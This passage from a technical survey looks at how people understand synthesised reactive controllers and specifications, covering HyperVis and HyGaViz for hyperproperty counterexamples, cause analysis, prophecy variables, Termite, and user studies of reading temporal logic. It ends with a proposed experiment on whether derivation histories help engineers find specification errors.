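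Analysing a finished controller gives more detail. In this kind of analysis, the specification covers a state's output if changing that output would violate the specification. Because the rest of the controller stays fixed, the analysis can make a solver's choice look like a requirement. In the four-state arbiter, switching off the grant in t3 would leave client 0 waiting forever, so the grant counts as required. Yet client 0's priority is the solver's choice, as the alternative repair shows. To reveal this, the analysis would have to change the grant and a transition together.

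### What "simple" means

In *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder*, Randour (2025) questions the usual measure of a strategy's simplicity, the amount of memory it needs when written as a Mealy machine. Researchers generally assume that controllers with less memory are easier to design and understand. Randour argues that this idea of simplicity comes partly from the choice of Mealy machines and can differ a lot from what an engineer would call simple.

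The measure can make a simple strategy look complicated. Suppose a controller must repeat one action N times to build up energy, then take another action and start again. An engineer would write this as a loop with a counter, but a Mealy machine needs N + 1 memory states, or 1,001 for a thousand repetitions. Similarly, the completion detector for 27 clients is short in Verilog but enormous as a Mealy machine.

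It can also make a complicated strategy look simple. A strategy that picks each move from the current position alone, with no memory, counts as the simplest kind. But if there are many positions and no pattern in the moves, it amounts to a huge table that nobody can understand.

Decision trees can expose a pattern where one exists. For a robot that has to reach the centre of a square grid, with coordinates from −100 to 100 in both directions, a table of moves has 40,401 entries. A decision tree first tests whether the robot is to the left or right of the centre and moves it sideways if so. Otherwise, it tests whether the robot is above or below. The same small tree works on a grid of any size. Choosing the tests is difficult because complicated tests keep the tree small but make each branch harder to follow.

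Randour considers programs inherently understandable but hard to generalise because they depend heavily on how the synthesis problem is written. No theory yet compares simplicity across all these forms.

The choice of representation also determines what counts as a small change in a derivation history. Adding a counter can take hundreds of operations in a state machine but only a line or two in a program. The histories of Baumeister and colleagues record changes to individual states and transitions, so they would be long for any controller that counts, even if an engineer could describe the change in one sentence.

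### Work since 2020

No published work appears to develop these repair histories further or test them on readers. Later research has used related ideas for other purposes.

Feeken and Fränzle (2024), in *Towards the Usage of Window Counting Constraints*, also synthesise in steps, but to keep the game small. Their constraints limit how often a system takes an action within a window of moves. For example, a factory vehicle might have to charge its battery in at least two of every ten moves. If a controller can keep to "at most k times in l moves", it can also do so for any shorter window. The tool therefore starts with a short window, which needs less memory, and discards the parts of the game where the controller cannot meet even this constraint before it lengthens the window. Feeken and Fränzle use this series of games only to save computation, but it could also supply reasons for a history,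 since each discarded part comes with a constraint that the controller could not meet there.

Other researchers explain what a finished system does on a particular trace. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, define a sufficient reason as a set of input values on the trace that guarantees the outcome, whatever the other inputs are. It is minimal if no smaller subset of those values guarantees the outcome. A contrastive explanation is a trace that lacks the outcome but is as close as possible to the original.

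Suppose both clients of the four-state arbiter send a request at the first step and never again. Client 1 then gets its grant at the third step instead of the second. The minimal sufficient reason for this delay is the two requests at the first step. A contrastive explanation is the trace in which only client 1 sends a request and gets its grant at the second step.

For some outcomes, no minimal set of inputs exists. If a client requests at every step and gets infinitely many grants, any infinite subset of its requests may be enough, so another request can always be left out. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe therefore also allow the reason to be a temporal property, such as "the client requests infinitely often". They prove that there is always exactly one weakest property of the inputs that guarantees the outcome, and show how to construct it.

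These explanations need only the finished controller and the trace, so they also work for hand-written systems and for controllers generated by a language model. They show directly that the simultaneous requests caused client 1's delay, which the repair history does not. But they don't explain why the arbiter has the rules it has. An engineer who wants to know whether client 0's priority was a requirement or an accident still has to compare the controller with the specification.

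## HyperVis and HyGaViz: interactive views of counterexamples and strategies

Baumeister and colleagues left an interactive display of their repair histories to future work. Bernd Finkbeiner and other researchers at CISPA have since helped to build two interactive tools that instead present the results of checking a finished system against a hyperproperty. HyperVis (2021) shows why a check failed, and HyGaViz (2024) shows why one succeeded.

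### Five views of one counterexample

The model checker MCHyper prints the traces of a counterexample as text, with one line for each signal at each step of each trace. For a symmetry requirement on a two-client arbiter, it prints 140 lines, and designers may have to copy the values into a table by hand to compare the traces. *Visual Analysis of Hyperproperties for Understanding Model Checking Results* (Horak, Coenen and colleagues, 2021) presents HyperVis, a browser-based tool with five views, built to replace this manual work.

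| View | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Formula | The HyperLTL formula, with bars underneath that mark its parts |
| Graph | The system as a Moore machine |
| Trace | A table with a column for each signal on each trace and a row for each step |
| Timeline | The same values in compact form, with time running from left to right |
| Explanation | Short sentences about the parts of the formula behind the violation |

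Each trace has its own colour, used in every view. When the user points at a time step, HyperVis marks it in the table and the timeline, along with the parts of the formula that matter at that step and the state each trace has reached in the graph. Buttons move both traces forward or backward one step at a time, as in a debugger.

A separate highlight button uses an automatic analysis that looks for a minimal set of signal values that explains why the formula is false. HyperVis then greys out everything else, and a filter can remove it.

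*Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that shows what the highlighting marks. A system reads a secret input h and sets a public output o, which is off at the first step. If h is on at the first step, o stays off at the second step and is on from the third step onward. If h is off at the first step, o comes on at the second step, but it goes off again at the third if h is on at the second. In every case, o is on from the fourth step onward.

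The specification is observational determinism, and the public input is off throughout, so any two traces must have equal outputs. MCHyper finds two that do not:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A, secret h | off | off | off | off |
| Trace A, output o | off | on | on | on |
| Trace B, secret h | on | on | off | off |
| Trace B, output o | off | off | on | on |

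HyperVis highlights the two values of o at the second step, so the engineer can see where the leak becomes visible. It does not highlight h, because it selects only signals that appear in the formula, and the formula for observational determinism does not include secrets. The engineer still has to follow both traces through the graph to discover that h at the first step made them diverge.

### Case studies and feedback from six experts

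The filter is most useful for large counterexamples. Horak and colleagues checked an open-source implementation of the I2C bus protocol with 254 latches and 86 inputs and outputs. The policy was that the bus's output should not reveal which component the master is addressing. The counterexample has two traces, so the table has 680 columns. Filtering leaves one output, which differs between the traces at one step.

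HyperVis could not draw a graph of this system, so the engineer learns where the leak appears but not how the system got there. The engineer also has to decide whether the leak is a fault at all, because the policy may be too strict. A master can hardly send addresses over the bus without them appearing on it.

In the other case study, an arbiter violates symmetry. Stepping through the counterexample shows that its two traces are identical. In both, the two clients request at the same time and client 0 gets the first grant. Symmetry would require client 1 to get that grant too. Horak and colleagues suggest adding a tie-breaking input, which also made symmetry realizable in the tests of BoSyHyper.

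Model-checking and visualisation researchers developed HyperVis through repeated discussions. They started with a clickable mock-up and then built a web prototype. They then realised that a clear picture of the whole counterexample would not be enough, so they added the automatic analysis. Three people tried an early version, and the researchers changed the menus, icons and formula editor in response to their comments.

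Six participants then joined feedback sessions by video call, each lasting about an hour. On average, they rated their own knowledge of model checking at 4.5 out of 5 and of hyperproperties at 4.0. The investigators first demonstrated the tool, then asked the participants to think aloud while working on three counterexamples.

| Counterexample | Task |
|---|---|
| A drone controller with a wrong transition | Find the fault and propose a fix |
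| The corrected drone controller with a wrong formula | Find the fault and edit the formula |
| A violation of mutual exclusion with 29 steps and 50 signals | Describe the violation |

All six correctly identified the violations within the time allowed. They mostly worked from the trace table and used the linked highlighting to find the matching information elsewhere. All of them appreciated the highlighting of relevant values, which one called "extremely important". Five started from the written explanations, while the sixth preferred the other views. Four stepped through the traces extensively and two only briefly. A common complaint was that the large example had no graph.

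Sessions like these can show that experts can use a tool, which views they rely on and what gets in their way. Horak and colleagues also take the positive feedback to confirm that the tool improves considerably on text output, but this is the participants' opinion, since nobody attempted the same tasks with the text alone. Six successes are weak evidence about experts in general. If only 60% of experts could solve these tasks, a group of six would still all succeed about one time in 20.

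In *INTENT*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2022) measured the benefit of interactive and visual features by having 18 people write TensorFlow code with a synthesis tool and with a version that lacked these features. Participants were more successful with the full tool and needed half the time.

The HyperVis tasks covered two parts of legibility, giving reasons and noticing faults. Participants did not have to predict what a system would do on new inputs.

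### Which events caused the violation

Coenen and colleagues extended the analysis to find responsible inputs even if the formula does not mention them. They adapted Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of cause, which handles cases where one possible cause pre-empts another. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe give the standard example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw seems not to be a cause if we only consider whether the bottle would have broken without it. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, her throw is still the cause. Either throw could be a minimal sufficient reason, since each would have been enough to break the bottle.

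In the definition of Coenen and colleagues, an event is the value of one signal at one step of one trace. A set of input events is a cause of the violation if it meets three conditions:

1. All the events occur in the counterexample.
2. Reversing one or more of them makes the traces satisfy the formula. The test may also hold some outputs at the values they had in the counterexample, which is called a contingency.
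3. No smaller subset meets the first two conditions.

In the example above, suppose h is off at the first step of trace B. Output o then comes on at the second step, as it does on trace A. But h is still on at the second step of trace B, and this now turns o off at the third step, so the outputs still differ. Because h at the second step had no effect in the original trace, the contingency keeps o on at the third step, as in the original, and the outputs agree. So h at the first step of trace B is a cause on its own. Without contingencies, the analysis would identify both inputs as the cause.

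The absence of h at the first step of trace A is another cause, because turning h on there would also make the outputs equal. A violation of this kind is a difference between two traces, so changing either trace can remove it.

A cause explains one counterexample, and the system may have other faults. If the engineer removes only the effect of h at the first step, o will always come on at the second step, but h at the second step will still determine whether o stays on at the third. The contingency correctly excludes this leak because it did not contribute to the violation, so the engineer has to run the model checker again to find it.

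To narrow down the candidates, the algorithm first uses a solver to determine which inputs forced the system to take each transition in the counterexample. It adds any other inputs that directly affect the truth of the formula. It then tries subsets of the candidates, starting with the smallest, by reversing the events and checking the formula again. If the violation remains, it looks for a contingency, which takes exponential time in the worst case. The algorithm handles only formulas with "for all" quantifiers.

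Coenen and colleagues tested it on six counterexamples, using a laptop.

| Counterexample | Time to find candidates | Minimal causes | Time to find all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leak above | 19 ms | 2 | 55 ms |
| System that leaks a secret input | 292 ms | 8 | 798 ms |
| Drone, first example | 33 ms | 5 | 367 ms |
| Drone, second example | 31 ms | 3 | 256 ms |
| Arbiter, smaller counterexample | 53 ms | 10 | 490 ms |
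| Arbiter, larger counterexample | 70 ms | 24 | 1,480 ms |

The analysis is fast enough for interactive use, but 24 causes are a lot to read. The formula for the larger arbiter requires equal grants on any two traces with equal requests. Of the 24 candidate events, 22 are requests and the other two are opposite values of the input tb_secret at the same step. HyperVis does not highlight tb_secret, although this input is the source of the leak.

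The requests appear as causes because the formula constrains the grants only if the requests are equal across traces. Changing one request on one trace makes them unequal, so the grants are no longer constrained. Such a request counts as a cause but doesn't explain the leak to the engineer. Coenen and colleagues suggest keeping only the candidates that are important inputs, such as secret ones. They compared the results with HyperVis's highlighting but did not test them with users.

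### A strategy as a certificate

If a formula also contains "there is", a successful check is hard to explain, because a certificate must provide a suitable partner for each of infinitely many traces. *Visualizing Game-Based Certificates for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner, Finkbeiner and Göbl, 2025) proposes using the second player's winning strategy in the game between "for all" and "there is" as the certificate. This strategy produces a suitable partner for any trace the first player chooses.

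In HyGaViz, the user is the first player. The user enters one or more finite-state systems and a formula, and the tool tries to synthesise a strategy by solving a parity game, as ltlsynt does. If it succeeds, the user clicks on the next state of each "for all" trace, and HyGaViz moves the other traces. Pointing at a state previews the tool's response. The user can also go back to an earlier position and try a different move.

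One example uses a security property called non-inference:

∀A ∃B. G(o_A ↔ o_B) ∧ G ¬h_B

For every trace A, there must be a trace B that has the same public output o but on which the secret h is never on. An observer can then never conclude that h was on. The system starts in state 0 and moves either to state 1, where h is on, or to state 2, where h is off. In both cases, o comes on at the next step.

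If the user moves A to state 1, HyGaViz moves B to state 2, because B must keep h off. If the user moves A to state 2, B must move there too. The outputs agree in both cases, so two plays are enough to see how the strategy handles both values of the secret.

With larger systems, a user can try only a small part of the strategy. A position in the game consists of the current state of each system and of the automaton that tracks the formula. Two copies of a system with 100 states and an automaton with four states can have up to 40,000 positions. Someone who plays for a few minutes sees perhaps a few dozen of these positions, while the proof covers them all.

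### Prophecy variables

The second player may have no winning strategy even if the formula is true, because it cannot see the future. In HyGaViz's other example, from the second step on, the value of a on trace B must equal the value of a on trace A one step later. A suitable B always exists, but the second player would have to guess the user's next move, so HyGaViz reports that it found no winning strategy.

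A prophecy variable solves this. It is a yes-or-no statement about the future of the "for all" traces, such as "a will be on at the next step of A". At every step the user must declare whether the statement is true, and the strategy can rely on the answer. Here the strategy gives B the value the user announced for A. If the user then makes a move that contradicts the announcement, HyGaViz makes them return to an earlier position.

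*Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) shows that realistic security properties need prophecies too. In one of its example programs, a hidden random choice determines whether the next public output will equal the next secret input or be its opposite. The program satisfies generalised noninterference, but the second player has to make the random choice before seeing the secret it must copy from one trace and the output it must copy from another. With one prophecy about the next secret and another about the next output, the player can choose the right branch. For example, if the secret will be off and the output on, it chooses the branch where they differ.

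Beutner and Finkbeiner also prove that, for any finite-state system and any formula with "for all" quantifiers followed by "there is" quantifiers, finitely many prophecies give the second player a winning strategy exactly when the formula is true. In the simplest case, the proof defines one prophecy for each pair of an automaton state and a system state. The prophecy is true if a suitable partner trace can still start from that system state, given everything the first player will do. These prophecies let the second player always pick a safe move.

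This completeness means more work for the user. In an example almost identical to the one in HyGaViz, a four-state automaton and a two-state system give eight prophecies, although one is enough. If a tool used all eight, the user would have to answer eight questions about the future at every step. HyGaViz relies on the user to supply suitable prophecies, and HyPro, the prototype that constructs them automatically, handles only small systems.

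Games can now provide certificates for other orders of quantifiers. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, assign each trace to its own player. Each player sees only the traces that come before its own in the formula. Otherwise, the player choosing a "there is" trace could react to a later "for all" trace and make a false formula appear true.

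Beutner and colleagues illustrate HyGaViz with the two examples above but report no user study or running times. The tool draws systems as graphs and is limited to small systems. Playing against a strategy plausibly helps people understand it, but there is no experimental evidence for this yet.

### A fault, a finished strategy or a derivation

| Display | What it presents | What a person can learn from it |
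|---|---|---|
| HyperVis | Traces that together violate a formula | Where the traces differ |
| Cause analysis | Input events behind the violation | Which inputs led to the difference |
| HyGaViz | A finished winning strategy | How the strategy responds to a chosen move |
| TraceVis | Simulated runs of a trained policy | Where the policy is likely to crash |
| Repair history | Successive controllers, with a counterexample for each group of changes | Why the earlier version had to change |

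Neither HyperVis nor HyGaViz shows how a controller was built. HyGaViz synthesises a strategy but displays only the result, and the user supplies the system.

HyperVis saves a new version of a project whenever the user edits the formula or the system, which is part of what a derivation display would need. Someone who corrects one violation after another would leave a series of versions with their counterexamples. However, Horak and colleagues describe no view that compares two versions or connects a change with the counterexample that prompted it. In the 2021 version of HyperVis, editing the system only redrew the graph and could not start a new check. Horak and colleagues suggest that later tools could apply their designs to synthesis and show how a system was derived.

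No published tool appears to do this for reactive controllers, although several show related information. The University of Twente's *GUI for Parity Games*, a student project, shows the steps a solver takes on a parity game. These steps explain how the algorithm works, but not why the controller needs a particular state.

Some tools for other kinds of program synthesis display the search. *Interpretable Program Synthesis* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows how a tool that writes programs from examples searches for them, either as a tree or as a sample of the programs tried so far. Participants with a greater tendency to engage with a problem preferred the tree, and the others preferred the sample. Assuage (Hu, Vaithilingam and colleagues, 2021) displays a ranked list of candidates during synthesis, and the user can guide the search by adding constraints or splitting the specification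 into smaller ones. *Explainable Program Synthesis by Localizing Specifications* (Nazari, Huang and colleagues) instead attaches "subspecifications" to parts of the finished program, much like a programmer's comments.

### What a derivation display would need

Judging from these tools and the repair histories, the display would have to store every intermediate controller and keep each state in the same place on the screen, so that only the change stands out. Beside each change, it would also have to show the trace that justified it, which the reader could run on the controller before and after the change.

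It would also have to name the property being added and show which properties each version satisfies. For the five-change history of the two-client arbiter, checking each version by hand gives this result:

| Version | Mutual exclusion | Fairness | No unrequested grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin | Yes | Yes | No |
| After change 1 | Yes | No | No |
| After change 2 | Yes | No | No |
| After change 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
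| After change 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| After change 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The table shows that the tool was adding the ban on unrequested grants, but the last two changes only restore the fairness that the first change broke.

The reader should be able to choose the inputs and watch any version respond, as in HyGaViz. They could then expose the wrong transition in the published drawing of the arbiter by sending a request from client 1, then one from client 0, then no request.

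Few readers would think of that sequence, so the display should also let them edit a controller and rerun the model checker. Redirecting the transition from t1 to t3 would produce a counterexample. If they instead reversed the order in which the arbiter serves simultaneous requests, the controller would pass, and they would know that client 0's priority was not a requirement.

For long histories, such as the 22 changes to the AMBA encoder, the display would also need some way to group changes.

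## How engineers and test subjects fared with specifications and synthesised controllers

### Termite and the failure of push-button synthesis

Evidence on how people cope with specifications and synthesised controllers comes from one development project, some university classes and a few experiments. The project dealt with device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. In *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool*, Ryzhyk and Walker (2016) report that no existing tool suited them, so they built Termite, which they describe as the first reactive synthesis tool for practising software developers.

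Termite's input language resembles C. The developer writes a model of the environment (for a driver, the device and the operating system) and an outline of the controller with gaps for the synthesised code. The developer also states goals that the controller must reach infinitely often, so the synthesis problem is a GR(1) game.

Ryzhyk and Walker's running example is a jukebox with a drum of records, a turntable and a mechanical arm. The goal is that every selection is eventually played. Termite's original controller satisfied the specification, but it left each record on the turntable after playing it, so the next customer had to wait while the arm put it back. An engineer could rule out this behaviour by adding a clause to the specification, but Ryzhyk and Walker found such clauses awkward and error-prone. Changing the generated code was usually easier.

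Early versions of Termite worked fully automatically. After several years of experiments, Ryzhyk and Walker concluded that this approach "consistently failed to produce satisfactory implementations". Specifications left out important requirements, the tool did not account for speed or power consumption, and the code was hard to read. Readability mattered to Ryzhyk and Walker because developers still inspect synthesised code to check its quality.

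Termite therefore lets the developer take part in writing the code. It first computes all the winning moves in every state, without help. The developer then asks for one statement at a time, and can keep it, change it or write something else. Termite simulates the unfinished program and checks that the controller can still win from every state the program can reach. In the jukebox, the developer adds a command to lift the record when it ends, and Termite takes this command into account when it generates the next code. The finished program still satisfies the specification, but a person has made some of the choices that a solver would otherwise make arbitrarily.

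Ryzhyk and Walker synthesised eight drivers, including ones for a webcam, a clock and a disk controller. Solving the game took between 25 and 645 seconds, and Termite generated 60% to 90% of the code without help. The specifications were four to 13 times as long as the resulting programs, so synthesis saves work only if developers can reuse the specifications. The model of the operating system, for example, works for every driver of the same class.

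### Playing against a counter-strategy

An engineer can learn why a specification is unrealizable by playing as the controller against the environment's winning strategy, called a counter-strategy, and losing.

*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* gives a counter-strategy for an arbiter that may grant requests only while an access signal is on. One client makes a single request, and from then on every input stays off. The player can either grant the request, which immediately breaks the access rule, or keep waiting and never serve the client. After a few moves, the player can see which assumption is missing.

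*RATSY*, a 2010 tool by Bloem, Cimatti and colleagues, turned this game into a debugging method. It first reduces the specification to an unrealizable core, a part that is unrealizable on its own. In the example, the access rule and the first client's right to an eventual grant form one core, so the player can ignore the second client. RATSY displays requirements as automata, highlights the current state of each and marks the transitions that are still possible. The player moves by clicking one of these transitions.

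RATSY also helps with specifications that are realizable but wrong. The user runs the synthesised controller and edits the trace of any unwanted behaviour to show what should have happened. RATSY then turns the edited trace into a new property. Saving the old trace with the new property would record why the engineer changed the specification. The repair histories of Baumeister and colleagues leave out this reason.

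Termite's debugger lets the user play the same game in source code. Suppose the jukebox model lacks the line that makes the arm start moving when it receives the command to place a record. The user, playing the controller, issues the command, but no confirmation ever arrives. The user then steps through the command and finds that the line is missing. Before they had the debugger, Ryzhyk and Walker searched for such faults by reading the specification, which took an unpredictable amount of time. With the debugger, a typical session took a few minutes.

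However, the player has to know what a good controller would do, and in the worst case writes the whole controller by hand before finding the fault. Ryzhyk and Walker concluded that synthesising a program takes much the same knowledge and skill as writing one. They recommend starting with part of the functionality and adding the rest gradually, so that little of the controller is new when something goes wrong.

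Counter-strategies can also be too large to follow, as they often have thousands of states. In *A Symbolic Justice Violations Transition System for Unrealizable GR(1) Specifications*, Kuvent, Maoz and Ringert (2017) replace them with symbolic summaries. Each summary includes invariants that show how the environment forces a violation. For the arbiter, one invariant might be "a request is waiting and access is off". The user can play against the summary too.

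Kuvent and colleagues tested the method on 14 unrealizable specifications for autonomous Lego robots and on benchmarks from the literature. Most summaries were much smaller than the corresponding counter-strategies, and the tool computed them orders of magnitude faster because it did not have to list every state. These results make it plausible that an engineer would find a summary easier to understand, but they do not measure understanding.

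### A semester of writing specifications

*Using Reactive Synthesis* (Ma'ayan and Maoz, 2023) reports a study of 20 undergraduates at Tel Aviv University. All could program well, and more than half already worked as software engineers, but they were new to formal methods. They used Spectra, a GR(1) synthesis tool, in a 13-week class. After a four-week introduction, they worked in pairs on four tasks: a robot that travels to a target, a patrolling robot, a cleaning robot with limited energy, and the traffic lights at a junction. Ma'ayan and Maoz analysed 2,809 chat messages and 599 versions of 88 specifications.

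Every team struggled with unrealizable specifications, which made up 12% of the specifications students submitted and came up in about a tenth of all discussions. Sometimes the tool's analysis was enough to solve the problem. One team learned from successive unrealizable cores that permanent fog or permanent roadworks would stop traffic forever, so it added assumptions that each would end.

This worked less well as specifications grew. One team waited more than half an hour for a core of 14 guarantees. Another received a counter-strategy with over 200 states and preferred to "change tactics" rather than study it. The symbolic summaries might have helped, but Ma’ayan and Maoz left them out of the class because they did not consider them ready for ordinary users.

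Six of the ten teams reported badly separated assumptions, which a controller can make false so that it no longer has to meet its guarantees. Students often noticed the fault only when they ran the controller, and one team's controller met none of its guarantees.

Ma'ayan and Maoz chose not to explain how the synthesiser works, so that the students would resemble typical engineers. As a result, the students could not predict which changes would make a check slow, or work out why a harmless-looking change had made the specification unrealizable. Some tried variants until one succeeded. One team replaced a construct with a counter and kept the new version without finding out what had been wrong with the old one.

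All the participants also found bugs in specifications that were realizable and well separated. One team had written assumptions where it meant guarantees. Most teams looked for these bugs by running the controller in an environment that behaved randomly, but some problems appeared only once in many runs. Spectra also has a viewer for stepping through a controller with chosen inputs. Students liked it for small specifications but found it too hard to use with many variables. A derivation display that works the same way could have the same problem.

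The study cannot show whether synthesis saved the students any work, because nobody solved the same tasks by ordinary programming. Several teams thought synthesis suited systems that depend heavily on their environment. One team named the junction as the best example and thought ordinary programming would have been easier for the other tasks.

Four student teams began adding requirements in small steps, using the history of their specification to help debug it. One team explained that if the specification had been realizable before, the newly added guarantee must be at fault. The new guarantee may instead be correct and conflict with an older mistake, but this reasoning still narrows the search for the error.

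The group has since used the same habit to speed up the tool. *Evolution-Aware Heuristics for GR(1) Realizability Checking* (Ma'ayan, Maoz and Ringert, 2025) compares each version of a specification with the previous one. If the old version was unrealizable and the engineer has only strengthened guarantees or weakened assumptions, the new one must be unrealizable too. In other cases, the solver can often start from the winning states it found last time.

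They tested this on 3,100 pairs of successive versions, recorded while 11 student teams worked on robot tasks. The shortcuts applied to 69% of the pairs, and in 24% they gave the answer without solving a game. The average time for a check fell from 34.6 to 23.4 seconds. Checks that had taken over a minute became about eight times as fast on average when a shortcut applied.

In these recordings, 40% of the versions were unrealizable, compared with 12% in the earlier class. Two likely reasons are that the tasks differed and that the new logs captured intermediate versions automatically, whereas the earlier students chose what to submit. The logs resemble a derivation history of a specification, but they record only the versions in order, without the reasons for the changes. The shortcuts could supply a few reasons, such as "still unrealizable, because you have only asked for more".

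### How well people read temporal logic

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) was prompted partly by a talk on robot planning, in which the speaker's introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. Greenman and colleagues then studied what people get wrong about LTL.

In the first round, 90 students in a logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them, which produced a list of likely misconceptions. Three more groups then answered a selection of questions: 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who explained their thinking aloud. The table shows how often they answered incorrectly.

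| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The first row counts only answers that revealed a misconception, so the full error rates may be slightly higher. The researchers did better on every task, but more than a quarter of the formulas they wrote were wrong.

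The most common writing error was to leave out "always". For an arbiter, this turns G(r → F g) into r → F g, which concerns only a request at the first step. A controller that grants once and never again satisfies it. Among reading errors, half of the 57 students forgot that in "x until y", y must eventually happen. Some also described the following formula as a red light that blinks forever:

G(red → (X ¬red ∧ X X red))

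The formula requires the light to blink forever once it has come on, but it is also true if the light never comes on. Anyone who overlooks cases like this will also overlook controllers that rely on them to satisfy a specification.

Checking a specification is harder than checking one trace, because the reader has to consider every behaviour the specification allows. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, to check specifications in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL with numerical signals and time limits. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no such plan existed.

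On average, participants correctly judged 45% of the 30 specifications they saw, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards approval, judging most valid specifications correctly but misjudging most of those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

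Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with the score (0.28), and the 13 participants who rated themselves familiar were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Earlier research on the specification language Z, reviewed by Siu and colleagues, found that years of experience mattered more than the type of training.

The presentation also made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants saw each specification as a formula, indented English text or a decision tree. They preferred the English but were no more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main problem. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed or assumed that people can interpret temporal logic specifications. None of them included a test of this on anyone but the authors.

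Several differences help explain why these participants did so much worse than those of Greenman and colleagues. Many of these participants had no training in logic, they chose between three answers instead of two, and they had to judge all possible plans. Siu and colleagues found signs of the same bias when they reanalysed the earlier data, since people had more trouble recognising traces that did not fit a formula than ones that did.

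Later research has not found an easy remedy. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method, but validation remained tricky. In *Tempus fugit*, Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026) teach people to read temporal logic through a browser game in which formulas control magic spells, but they report no user study.

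### What a derivation history asks of its readers

A derivation history consists largely of formulas and traces, so it can help only readers who can judge them. At each step, the reader has to see why the trace violates the property. This is similar to the task that Greenman and colleagues' participants did best on, but somewhat easier because the tool has already found the violation.

Small error rates still add up over a long history. If a reader misunderstands one trace in eight, and the errors are independent, the chance of understanding every step is about 50% for the arbiter's five-step history and about 5% for the six-client encoder's 22 steps.

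The reader must also judge whether each property is what the project needs, and the tool cannot help with that. Bias towards approval is especially dangerous here. Every step in a history shows a fault and then its repair, so a reader may conclude that no faults remain and become more confident in a bad specification.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a derivation history helps. A test could use small controllers, half of them synthesised from specifications with a planted error. Each controller would satisfy its formal specification, but the faulty ones would violate a requirement given to participants in plain English.

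Researchers would assign participants at random to one of three groups:

| Group | What participants see in addition to the requirements, the specification and the final controller |
|---|---|
| Controller only | Nothing |
| Traces | The counterexamples from the history, in random order, as examples of forbidden behaviour |
| History | Every intermediate controller in order, with the counterexamples that justified each change |

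The traces group is necessary because examples may help by themselves, and Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example executions alongside a specification. If the history group did no better than the traces group, the order and the intermediate controllers would add nothing.

The planted errors should include both wrong clauses and missing ones, because a history is likely to help more with wrong clauses. Suppose a client should be allowed to keep the bus while no other client requests it, but the engineer has written G(g₀ → X ¬g₀), which forbids two grants in a row to client 0. When the tool adds this clause to a controller that allows such grants, it can justify the repair with a trace in which client 0 keeps the bus while no other client requests it. A reader may notice that this supposed fault is the intended behaviour. A missing clause produces no counterexample and therefore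 no step in the history, so the reader would have to notice the omission without seeing a trace.

The questions should cover all three parts of legibility. Participants would predict the controller's outputs for new inputs, and researchers can score the predictions by running the controller. Participants would also say whether the specification requires a certain choice, such as serving client 0 first, or whether the tool made it. Researchers can check the answer by trying to synthesise a controller that meets the specification but chooses differently. Participants would then look for the planted error and give an input sequence that exposes it.

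Researchers should report results for faulty and correct controllers separately, since someone who approves everything would get half of them right. Participants should also rate their confidence, to show whether a history makes them more confident in wrong answers. Everyone should have the same time, because a history takes longer to read than a single controller.

The participants should include engineers with and without training in logic. Before the main test, all of them could take a pretest drawn from the trace questions that Greenman and colleagues published. If reading ability limits the value of a history, people who do well on these questions should gain the most from it.

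Such an experiment would need only about 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-percentage-point difference between groups, if scores vary as much as they did for Siu and colleagues. Showing each person fewer than 30 controllers would make the scores more variable and so require more people. Testing whether the benefit depends on reading ability would also require a larger sample.

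The controllers must be small enough for the existing repair tool but large enough that the fault is not obvious at a glance. Four to eight states seems reasonable, and Baumeister and colleagues' prototype has already produced histories for controllers of this size. The results might not carry over to specifications like those for the junction, which had a median length of about 200 lines.
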